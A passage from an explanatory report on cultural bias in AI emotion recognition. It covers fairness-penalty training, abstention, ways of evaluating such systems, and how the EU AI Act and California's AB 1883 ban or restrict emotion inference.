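Using the widest gap keeps an average from hiding a large disparity in one language. The weight λ starts at zero so the model can learn the task first. After each check on separate data, λ changes by 0.5 × (measured gap − 0.02), within limits of 0 and 10. A gap of 0.10 would raise λ by 0.04.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-Audio, an open speech model, using 29,252 utterances of television dialogue in matching versions. The table gives F1 as a percentage. The gender gap is the average difference, in points, between men and women on sensitivity, false-alarm rate, F1 and accuracy.

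| Training | F1, speech only | Gender gap | F1, speech and transcript | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 5.5 | 34.6 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary | 47.5 | 5.0 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Adjustable penalty | 51.4 | 4.3 | 57.7 | 3.5 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 47.6 | 2.9 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 10 | 29.7 | 2.5 | 30.9 | 2.5 |

With speech alone, the adjustable penalty gave a better F1 and a slightly smaller gap than ordinary training. With the transcript added, the gap didn't shrink. The differences are small, and Pang and colleagues report results from only one random seed, so the ranking might change in another training run. In German, using speech alone, the accuracy gap between men and women was 9.2 points after training with the penalty, compared with 3.3 for the untrained model.

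The large fixed penalties produced the smallest gaps in the table, but mostly by making the model worse for everyone. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a good system unless accuracy is also high. *CO-VADA* (2025), which alters the voices in the training data, left F1 at about 0.65 but narrowed the gaps less, cutting the gender gap in sensitivity from 27.8 to 23.3 points.

Developers could apply the same penalty to cultural groups. They would need to know people's groups during training, but the finished agent would not have to guess a user's background.

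However, the penalty can only equalise errors as the labels define them. The Japanese and German dialogue kept the emotion labels of the English original, so a Japanese line counts as angry because it was labelled angry in English. Like the invented detector, a model could close every gap that annotators can see and still miss the people in group B.

### Holding back when unsure

An agent could also decline to estimate a user's emotion when its confidence is low. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on five image and text datasets, none about emotion. Average accuracy rose when models could skip the examples they were least sure of, but accuracy rose less, or even fell, for the groups on which the models did worst.

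In one task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another. When they answered only the half of cases they were most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next-lowest. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the lowest group fell as the model answered fewer cases, because it was often most confident when it was wrong. Letting models abstain helped every group when the researchers first trained them to be about equally accurate across groups.

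Confident errors are to be expected when people mask their feelings, because a model that has learned that smiles mean happiness will label a broad polite smile as happiness with high confidence.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five copies of a face classifier to try to separate two sources of uncertainty. If each copy's prediction is uncertain, the face is probably ambiguous. If the copies make confident predictions that disagree, the picture is probably unlike anything in their training data. The measure of ambiguity correlated fairly well (0.66) with disagreement among human annotators.

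The measure of unfamiliarity was moderately good at detecting badly corrupted pictures. On a different dataset of faces, however, it scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 86% to 71%. Inoshita and Ueno regard the low score as a merit, because the new faces were only a mild change. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the datasets having different annotators. But a company taking its agent to a new country should worry that accuracy could drop by 15 points without the measure detecting the change.

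What happens after the agent abstains also matters. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider lending, where applicants from under-represented groups may get more uncertain predictions and so wait longer for a human decision. They prefer to show the decision-maker the prediction with a warning, but are unsure whether this improves decisions. In a call centre, staff who see the word "angry" on a screen might be influenced by it despite a warning. An unsure agent could instead keep its tone neutral and offer to transfer the caller to a person.

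### Asking the user

Faces can be an especially poor guide to emotion when people talk to machines. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, had 20 people talk to a humanoid robot and then report how they felt. Many looked serious and concentrated even when they felt good, unlike the MIT students, who smiled when frustrated. A language model that analysed their words matched their reports more closely than the face software did.

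Asking users questions may matter more than estimating their emotions accurately. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support companion for 14 days and compared its estimates with the participants' own ratings over 1,093 sessions. The size of its errors had little relation to how well people felt it understood them. They felt understood when it explored what had happened and acknowledged their feelings, and it fell short when it forgot their corrections.

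People may also want to decide which emotion the software shows. Some users of *Speejis* (2025), a voice-messaging tool that adds emojis to match the speaker's emotion, disagreed with the emotion it detected. Their discussions with the researchers led to the idea that the speaker should sometimes choose the emotion even when the software is right.

Cultural display rules also affect what people say when asked how they feel. If the bank's assistant asks its customer whether she is annoyed, she will probably say no. Self-image also affects people's answers. In *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025), participants who saw themselves as emotionally stable responded less to emotional material, and one explained, "I know this is sad, but I won't cry over it".

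The assistant could ask what she wants instead of what she feels. If it asks "Shall I put you through to a colleague?", she can accept without admitting to annoyance. It could offer this to every caller after a second failed request for the reference number, so that groups A and B would get the offer equally often without any estimate of emotion. This would take more staff time, and callers who have learned not to trouble people might still decline. But she would know what answer she had given and could change it, unlike a preference the assistant had inferred.

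### How to find out whether a remedy worked

A sound test would use people with real problems talking to the actual agent, because acted emotions are too easy to recognise. Straight afterwards, each person would privately tell the researchers, rather than the company, how they felt, since a customer who is polite to a bank on the phone may also be polite on its feedback form.

Researchers should ask separately where participants grew up, where they live, which languages they speak and how they describe their culture. They should then publish sensitivity and false-alarm rates for each group in each setting. People are expected to behave differently when complaining to a bank than when chatting with a companion app, so one overall figure could hide opposite errors in the two settings.

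These tests need many people. Suppose a study has 250 users from group B, 50 of them frustrated, and the agent detects 21 of the 50. Its sensitivity is 42%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 56%. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap in sensitivity between two groups, researchers would need roughly 350 frustrated people in each group, or 1,750 users per group if one in five is frustrated.

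Many sessions from a few people can't replace sessions from many people, because one person's sessions resemble each other. Inoshita and Ueno calculated their confidence intervals by randomly resampling their test pictures 2,000 times. A study with repeated sessions should resample people instead, keeping each person's sessions together.

Group results also miss anyone who doesn't fit the groups. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) partly addresses this by calculating accuracy for each speaker and summarising the inequality with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. This could reveal that a system fails some bicultural users badly even if its national averages look equal.

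Some errors would remain even with better data, models and design. No camera or microphone can detect a feeling that leaves no trace. The situation may suggest the feeling, but people react differently to the same delay. First-time users have no personal baseline, and some people will hide their feelings even in a private questionnaire, so the reference data will also contain errors. If the bank customer smiles, says it's no trouble, turns down the offer of a colleague and later ticks "satisfied", neither the bank nor the researchers will have any record that she was annoyed.

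## What do laws ban, and what do they allow on conditions?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, restricts systems that read emotions, partly because of cultural variation. The lawmakers gave this reason in one of the Act's recitals, the numbered opening passages that explain a law's purpose but create no duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, they had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, particularly because expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". They also feared that the systems could discriminate against individuals or whole groups. The Commission's later guidance on the Act cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the review by Barrett and colleagues.

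The Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions, and allows it on conditions almost everywhere else. Its key term, "emotion recognition system", covers any AI system whose purpose is to work out what people feel or intend from their biometric data. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, biometric data, such as a face image, is personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

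### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has forbidden companies and public bodies to sell, put into service or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers chose these settings mainly because of the imbalance of power, since workers and students can't easily refuse.

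In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines explaining how it interprets the ban. They don't bind the courts, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from them.

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly. The term covers shops, cars and video meetings as well as offices, and it includes freelancers, trainees and volunteers. It also includes job applicants, so an employer may not read emotions during recruitment or a probation period. If HireVue had still been scoring applicants' faces in 2025, and had inferred emotions from them, its EU customers would have had to stop using those scores.

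In the EU, a call centre may not track its employees' anger with webcams or voice software. It may let a worker use such software for her own training, but only if the results never reach the people who assess or promote her. Cogito's alerts went to a dashboard that MetLife's supervisors could see, and an EU employer could not use the software that way to the extent that it infers a worker's emotions from her voice. The Commission also rules out software that monitors the emotional tone of team video calls, even to prevent conflict.

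The ban on emotion inference covers educational institutions of every kind and level, as well as their admissions procedures. A school may not use emotion recognition to measure pupils' interest or attention. A learner may choose a language app that reads her emotions, but her school may not require her to use it. An exam system may track students' eye movements to catch cheating, but not to detect anxiety. Trainee actors and teachers may practise with emotion recognition in role play if the results don't affect their grades.

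### Smiles, text and other borderline cases

The Act does not count "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions" as emotion recognition. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but software that infers from a smile that a newsreader is happy is recognising an emotion. The law separates an expression from the emotion an observer infers from it, much as psychologists do.

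The ban does not seem to apply to an employer who pays cashiers by the number of smiles, because counting smiles doesn't require inferring any feeling. Yet workers who learned to keep a serious face in front of strangers would earn less. However, the Commission says a company can't escape the ban by claiming that its software detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

The Commission interprets the ban as not covering written text. Article 5(1)(f) refers only to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" and doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission limits it to biometric data to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act. On this reading, an employer may not infer a worker's mood from her face, voice, posture or typing rhythm, but the ban does not stop the employer from inferring it from the words in her emails. Text is no less prone to misreading, since outsiders in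 the customer-service study by Labat and colleagues often misjudged what customers felt from their messages.

According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, it is also unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a side function, such as meeting transcription tools. Nor is it clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both.

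The largest doubt is about what counts as biometric data. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, counts data as biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition has no such requirement, and the Commission uses the Act's definition for the ban. But under recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the GDPR's narrower definition, software that reads moods but can't identify anyone could fall outside the ban, and this probably includes many emotion classifiers.

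### Medical and safety exceptions

The Commission also reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of devices that carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. It does not allow an employer to monitor staff for stress, burnout or depression. But an employee with autism may use emotion recognition to help understand colleagues.

The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so a shop can't rely on it to detect theft by employees. An employer could measure stress or loss of concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but couldn't use the data to assess their performance. Even then, the use must be strictly necessary, and the employer must consider less intrusive alternatives. Software that detects tired drivers needs no exception, because the Act classes fatigue and pain as physical states,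 not emotions.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The Act's chapter on penalties took effect in August 2025, six months after the ban. Member states may protect workers more strongly than the Act does. The Commission gives the example of a national law that removes the medical exception at work.

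### High-risk systems: customers, patients and everyone else

Outside work and education, Annex III of the Act classifies emotion recognition systems as high-risk. This classification imposes duties on both the provider and the deployer but does not ban the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain examples of systems that belong in the category:

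- call-centre software that estimates customers' satisfaction or anger from their voices, including software that decides when to pass a caller to a human agent
- a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood and suggests improvements, even if nobody else sees the results
- police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture"
- cameras that watch a concert audience so that the organisers can send guards to an area where the mood is turning aggressive
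- a tool that measures players' excitement or frustration in order to improve a video game

The bank's assistant is nearly identical to the call-centre example. If it estimates the customer's annoyance from her voice and uses the estimate to decide whether she reaches a member of staff, it is a high-risk system. If she types her complaint and the assistant judges her mood from the words alone, it is not an emotion recognition system, even though the consequences for her could be the same.

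The main duties concern data, testing and oversight. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Of these duties, this one comes closest to covering culture. A provider that trained its classifier on actors in Toronto and sold it to a bank in Lisbon would have to show that the data suited Lisbon.

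Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, and deployers must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those staff should be able to interpret the output correctly and avoid trusting it automatically. The managers at the British call centres would probably not meet this standard, since many had a limited understanding of how their scoring software worked.

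None of these articles specifies whose account of an emotion counts as correct, so a provider might satisfy them by testing its system against annotators' labels, which don't capture feelings that people hide.

Technical standards could settle the matter, but most of them don't exist yet. European standards bodies missed deadlines to write them by April 2025 and then by August 2025. They had published one standard by October 2026, on how providers manage quality, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

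The delay is one reason why lawmakers postponed the duties, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. In the regulation, lawmakers also cited slow preparations in the member states, which had to set up supervisory bodies and procedures for checking products. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. An emotion-reading product that a company launches before December 2027 and does not significantly redesign could therefore avoid them for years.

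Mills cites the Commission's estimate that compliance adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of some high-risk systems. A proper test of cultural error needs large samples, so it might use up much of that amount.

### General-purpose assistants

Many affect-aware agents run on general-purpose models that their makers did not build to read emotions. Whether such an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. Under the Act, that definition includes what the provider states in the instructions for use and in "promotional or sales materials", as well as in the technical documents.

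Advertising can therefore affect an assistant's legal status. Google's claims for "Affective dialog" suggest that responding to emotion is an intended purpose of the product, whereas OpenAI made no such claim for GPT-Live. Two models might react to a strained voice in the same way, but only the one advertised as responding to emotion might count as an emotion recognition system. It is also doubtful whether a model "infers" an emotion when it adjusts its reply to a tone of voice without producing a label.

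In its draft guidelines, the Commission writes that it doesn't matter whether evaluating people is a system's only purpose or one of several. A company can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting the work between several components or AI agents that work together, because the Commission looks at the combined system. Adding a human check doesn't change the classification either. The Act lets a provider exempt a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Estimating a customer's mood to decide how to treat her probably counts as profiling.

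The Commission also says that AI companions that work through language are not high-risk as such. A companion that takes voice or video calls could be high-risk if its provider intends it to identify emotions from those calls, though most users would see no difference between the two kinds of companion.

Under Article 25, a company that buys a general-purpose assistant and gives it a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on new duties. If a bank instructs an ordinary voice model to listen for anger and transfer angry callers, the bank may become responsible for the duties on data and testing, even though it has no access to the model's training data.

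All of this rests on draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, and its page for them offers only the draft. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned, and the Commission promised to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The passage on companions may well change, because it refers to the wrong point of Annex III.

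### Telling people that a system is reading them

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act has required deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them, whether the system works during the conversation or analyses a recording afterwards. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

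According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the deployer must disclose that the system is operating but, under this article, not what it is for. The bank would have to tell its customer that the assistant reads her emotions, but not that her apparent mood decides whether she reaches a person. However, the GDPR separately obliges companies to tell people why they process their data.

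*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties began. That left companies little time to prepare. The Commission has also backed a voluntary code of practice for labelling AI-generated content, but it doesn't cover emotion recognition, so each deployer has to work out for itself how to inform people.

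Because of the postponement, the two conditions start 16 months apart. From August 2026 a customer in the EU has a right to know that a system is reading her emotions, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not require anyone to have tested whether the system reads people like her correctly.

### Taking a user's background into account

Developers may want to know which group a user belongs to so they can reduce cultural error, but the Act restricts how they can find out. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, religion or certain other traits. The Commission's examples include a system that claims to deduce race from a voice.

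This could affect culture-adjusted models like the one in *Beyond Universality*. An agent that inferred each user's race from her face and chose settings to match would risk breaking the ban. But the boundary isn't clear. The Commission does not consider sorting people by skin colour banned, and its draft guidelines list an airport system that groups passengers by inferred ethnic origin as high-risk, not prohibited.

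Developers may still label and filter lawfully collected datasets by such traits, for instance to make sure every group is represented. An agent may also ask the user about her background, since her answer is not biometric data.

To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company needs data on people's ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects as a special category. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 extends this permission to deployers, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the use is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. The bank could therefore use its customers' ethnic origin to test the assistant even if the supplier had not.

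### The Budapest Bank decision

European regulators could act against emotion recognition before the AI Act existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse the voices of customers and employees for emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the bank breached several of the GDPR's main principles and that the authority ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voices.

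The GDPR lets a company process personal data for its own legitimate interests only if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh them. The authority found that the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately, because employees depend on their employer. Lawmakers later gave much the same reason for the ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act.

The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, but applied closer scrutiny because of the risks of AI. The case is therefore a precedent for regulating emotion inference from any kind of personal data, including text, which the AI Act's ban does not cover.

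The decision also went further than the Act by covering both halves of the bank's system. The Act now bans only the half that analysed employees and classes the half that analysed customers as high-risk. The GDPR continues to apply alongside the Act, so a European bank could meet every condition for a high-risk system and still lose a case like this one.

### California's ban

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The bill adds section 1581 to the state's Labor Code. Under that section, an employer may not use a workplace surveillance tool that applies AI to employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". The section also bans collecting neural data (measurements of nervous system activity).

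An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in April 2026, also restricted facial recognition, inferences from the way a worker walks, and tools that identify workers engaged in legally protected activities such as organising a union. Business groups objected that a blanket ban would cover useful tools, including software that detects shouting or calls for help and software that flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Cities and counties worried about the bill's effect on ordinary security cameras. The legislature dropped most of these restrictions but kept those on emotion inference and neural data.

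The law defines a surveillance tool as almost anything that collects employees' data, activities, communications (including written ones) or behaviour by means other than a person watching directly. Section 1581 does not limit the ban on predicting emotions to biometric data, so the ban also covers software that infers a worker's mood from her chat messages. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes the ban more narrowly, as one on predicting emotions from biometric data.

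An employer who breaks the law may have to pay up to $500 for each violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, and in court they can ask for punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop the practice. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If each employee counts as one, a call centre with 200 workers would face at most $100,000 in penalties, but if each analysed call counts as one, the total could be much higher.

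AB 1883 exempts the development of aircraft for the national airspace and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. The law sets no starting date, so the ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule.

### How the two bans differ

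The table compares the EU's ban, as the Commission reads it, with California's.

| | EU, Article 5(1)(f) | California, section 1581 |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Covered | Not mentioned, so probably not covered |
| Freelancers and contractors | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Students | Covered | Not covered |
| Emotions inferred from text | Not covered | Covered |
| Must the data be biometric? | Yes | No |
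| Customers | Not covered by the ban, but high-risk | Probably not covered |
| Medical use | Allowed with approved devices | No exception |
| Safety use | Allowed if strictly necessary for life or health | Unclear |
| Other exemptions | Systems used only for the military, defence or national security | Some federally required work on aircraft, space and defence |
| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation |
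| Start | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither ban is stricter in every respect. The EU's ban could cover HireVue's old facial analysis, but California's probably could not, because it protects employees, defined as people "employed by an employer", and applicants aren't employed yet. It is less clear whether California's ban covers contractors. The April version expressly included them and the final one doesn't, but the final one defines employing broadly, as engaging or permitting someone to work, so it could be argued that contractors are still covered.

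In the opposite case, a company scores the mood of its staff from their emails, which California bans but the EU's Article 5(1)(f) does not. Both laws would have protected the American teacher whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed, whose employer rated her face and voice during online lessons.

The safety clause is the least certain part of the Californian law. In April the bill allowed surveillance tools for safety only if they did not infer emotions. The final version does not prohibit an employer from using a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could argue that the condition after "otherwise" doesn't limit the words before it, so employers may use tools that read emotions for safety. A worker could reply that the whole sentence protects only tools that don't read emotions. If a court accepts the employer's reading, California's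 exception would be wider than the EU's, because the law doesn't define safety or require that the tool be necessary.

The ban's wording is also unclear about calls with customers. It covers tools used "on employees" but forbids inferences about "an individual's" emotional state. A program that records both sides of a call to rate the customer's anger collects an employee's communications and infers an individual's emotion, so it may fall under the ban. The legislature probably did not mean to ban such programs, since the law is about workers.

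### Rules elsewhere

Several other governments have adopted or proposed rules that mention emotion, but not all of these rules restrict reading it. Britain, where Pannini and Benassi found that sentiment analysis influenced call-centre pay, is outside the EU and has relied on data protection law. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations in October 2022 that emotion analysis technologies were immature and could discriminate against people, but it did not ban them.

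Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. Like California's ban, it isn't limited to biometric data. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, 20 times California's maximum.

New York, by contrast, has required providers of AI companions since November 2025 to maintain a procedure for detecting and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The duty concerns what users express, so it does little for someone who has learned to hide despair.

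China's internet regulator proposed a more general duty in December 2025, in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The regulator issued the draft for public comment, so providers' actual obligations depend on the final wording. Such a duty would make the accuracy of these assessments a legal matter for every user, including those whose habits of expression the system reads badly.

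## Are sector bans or conditional use the better answer to cultural misreading?

In the EU, a call centre may not use voice software to track its workers' anger, but it may track callers' anger if it meets the AI Act's conditions. Lawmakers gave cultural variation as one reason for the ban, but a worker and a caller may have learned the same habits of pausing and raising their voices. The software would then misjudge both of them in the same way.

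### Who wants which rule

The strictest proposal came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the EDPB and EDPS (2021) called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted the law to prohibit it except for well-specified purposes in health and research. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, backed them in *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*.

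Lawmakers chose a sector ban for work and education. In *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer law blog, Marassi (2025) calls the start of the Act's prohibitions a significant milestone for workers' rights. Marassi also points out that the ban leaves out others, such as people who phone call centres and shop customers. California's ban has a similar gap. Labour unions sponsored it along with eight other AI bills, and the governor signed seven of the nine, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

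Business groups preferred conditions to bans. In objections printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition that included TechNet, a technology industry association, and the California Grocers Association agreed that there should be "guardrails" on how employers use such tools and when they may use the results against a worker. But it didn't want employers to lose software that detects calls for help, unsafe driving or inappropriate behaviour towards customers.

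None of these examples necessarily requires estimating anyone's emotions. Software can detect a shout from its loudness, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* class a raised voice with a smile, which the ban allows software to detect. A camera in a lorry can detect that the driver is looking at a phone, and a program can identify a threat or a slur from the words. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the Californian bill, argued that employers could achieve all the coalition's aims just as well by other methods.

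The objection is stronger in borderline cases. A cheer and a cry for help can be equally loud, and a tool that told them apart by how frightened the voice sounded would be inferring emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the distinction between emotions, visible expressions and physical states such as fatigue is narrow, so regulators may have to judge each product separately. Even so, emotion software wouldn't help a cashier who tries to sound calm while someone is threatening her.

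### What if software read every culture equally well?

People who want a ban argue that the science is weak, that workers and students can't easily refuse, and that reading someone's feelings is intrusive even when the reading is right. To separate these arguments, suppose a developer has solved the cultural problem, so that the software has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in every group, measured against what people privately say they felt.

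The argument for a ban based on weak science would be much less persuasive. The EDPB and EDPS recommended banning AI systems of unproven scientific validity, and a ban on that ground should end when someone proves that the system works. Equal error rates alone wouldn't prove that. If the invented detector had the same error rates for everyone as it has for group A, about a third of its alarms would still be wrong.

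More accurate readings wouldn't weaken the argument from unequal power, because workers would be no more able to refuse them. But this argument doesn't match the limits of the EU's ban very well. A person stopped by the police has less choice than most employees, yet the Commission's draft guidelines class a body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" as high-risk, not prohibited. A bank customer with a missing transfer also has little choice, since she can't simply switch banks that afternoon.

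Better software would strengthen the argument from intrusion, because it would expose more of the feelings that people choose to hide. Oakland Privacy described how we feel on a given day as "literally what privacy is made of". The argument applies to callers as much as to workers, but much less to someone who knowingly turns on emotion reading.

Cultural misreading alone supports banning the software in every setting, but only until someone shows that it works for the people it will be used on. A permanent ban at work depends on the arguments about power and intrusion. The EU's ban follows the argument about power, so it doesn't cover the caller, even though cultural variation affects her just as much.

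The table shows whether each approach would stop software from reading a person's emotions in three cases.

| | Near-total ban | Sector ban | Conditional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee scored by voice software | Yes | Yes | No, but someone must test the software |
| Caller whose mood a company tracks | Yes | No | No, but someone must test the software and tell her about it |
| User of an assistant that adapts to tone | Yes, if adapting to tone counts as inferring emotion | Not outside work and education | No, and the duties depend on how the provider describes the product |

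### An employee scored by voice software

Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company. She told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with technology designed to score her empathy. Her difficulty resembles that of group C, whose ordinary speech differs from the detector's baseline, although hers isn't cultural. An accent or a habit of speaking softly could cause a colleague the same trouble.

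The main advantage of a ban is that a worker like Pillion doesn't have to prove that the software misreads her. A regulator only has to show that the tool infers emotions. Under conditional use, someone would have to show that it gives certain voices lower scores, which takes data on many workers that only the employer or the supplier is likely to have.

A supplier might reply that its software treats empathy as a way of speaking, not an emotional state. The European Commission has tried to block such arguments by refusing to let companies relabel anger as an "angry attitude". California's law has no equivalent passage. Counting pauses and interruptions, like counting smiles, involves no inference about feelings, so neither ban clearly covers it. A worker who pauses out of courtesy could still lose points. A sector ban therefore stops software from mislabeling a worker's feelings, but it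 doesn't stop an employer from treating one culture's manners as the standard.

She may also have trouble finding out what the software recorded. California's ban doesn't require employers to tell workers about the tools they use. The state's consumer privacy law gives people, now including employees, the right to ask a business what information it holds about them. But it doesn't apply to public employers or the smallest companies, as Oakland Privacy told the committee.

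Contesting a score is harder still. An earlier version of AB 1883 let workers sue, but its author dropped that right in a Senate committee, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. A worker now has to persuade the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, but doesn't explain how they would if they can't bring a case.

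Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (2026), a law firm's summary written before the governor signed the bill, adopts the narrower reading of the law's unclear safety clause. Under that reading, an employer couldn't use software that checks a worker's voice for fear, even to protect her.

The business coalition's idea of guardrails suggests a compromise in which employers could read workers' emotions but not punish them for the results. The EU's exception for personal training works much the same way. But a worker can't see whether her manager has looked at the results before deciding on a promotion, so she has to trust the employer to keep them out of the decision.

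### A caller whose mood a company tracks

The EU's ban still lets companies read customers' emotions for many purposes. The European Commission gives the examples of using customers' voice messages to personalise advertising and using bank cameras to look for people about to commit a robbery. A misreading by the bank's cameras could matter far more than one in a call about a late transfer. A system trained on people with other habits may wrongly flag a customer as suspicious for avoiding eye contact out of respect or keeping a blank face in front of strangers. A company that used its readings to exploit or manipulate customers might break other parts of the Act.

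Software that analyses callers' emotions usually picks up the employee's voice too. The Commission accepts that some systems will incidentally infer the emotions of staff, as when a stadium's cameras also film the security guards. It treats these systems as outside the ban if their main aim is to assess other people, but expects deployers to make sure that staff aren't harmed as a result. A call centre using software to track callers' emotions would therefore have to set it up to ignore the workers' side of the conversation, or at least make sure that side was never used against them.

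The EU's duty to inform people means the caller should at least know that software is reading her emotions. She won't necessarily know what it concluded, so she may not be able to tell if it misread her. Disclosure may even widen the gap between groups. Once customers know that a bank listens for frustration, some will exaggerate theirs to reach staff faster. People who learned early that sounding angry is rude are the least likely to try this.

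If the bank transfers frustrated callers and leaves her with the assistant, she has few ways to object. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision, but only if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A longer wait for help probably doesn't qualify. The GDPR lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. She is the best authority on whether she was annoyed, so she could ask the bank to correct a record that describes her as content, but the call would be long over by then.

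A near-total ban would spare the bank's customer all this. She would lose little, because the bank could still offer every caller a colleague after a second failed request. Emergency services would lose more. The Commission mentions software that analyses emergency callers' voices as a use outside the workplace ban, and it is unclear whether the health exception proposed by the EDPB and EDPS would cover it. But display rules could also do great harm here, since a caller who keeps her voice steady might wait longer for an ambulance.

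### A user of an assistant that adapts to tone

People who talk to a general-purpose assistant at home have usually chosen to, and they may like it when the assistant slows down because they sound tired. A sector ban can protect them only when they use the assistant at work or in class. If an employer supplies an assistant with a feature such as Google's "Affective dialog", the EU's workplace ban might apply, but it isn't clear whether adjusting a reply to someone's tone counts as inferring their emotions.

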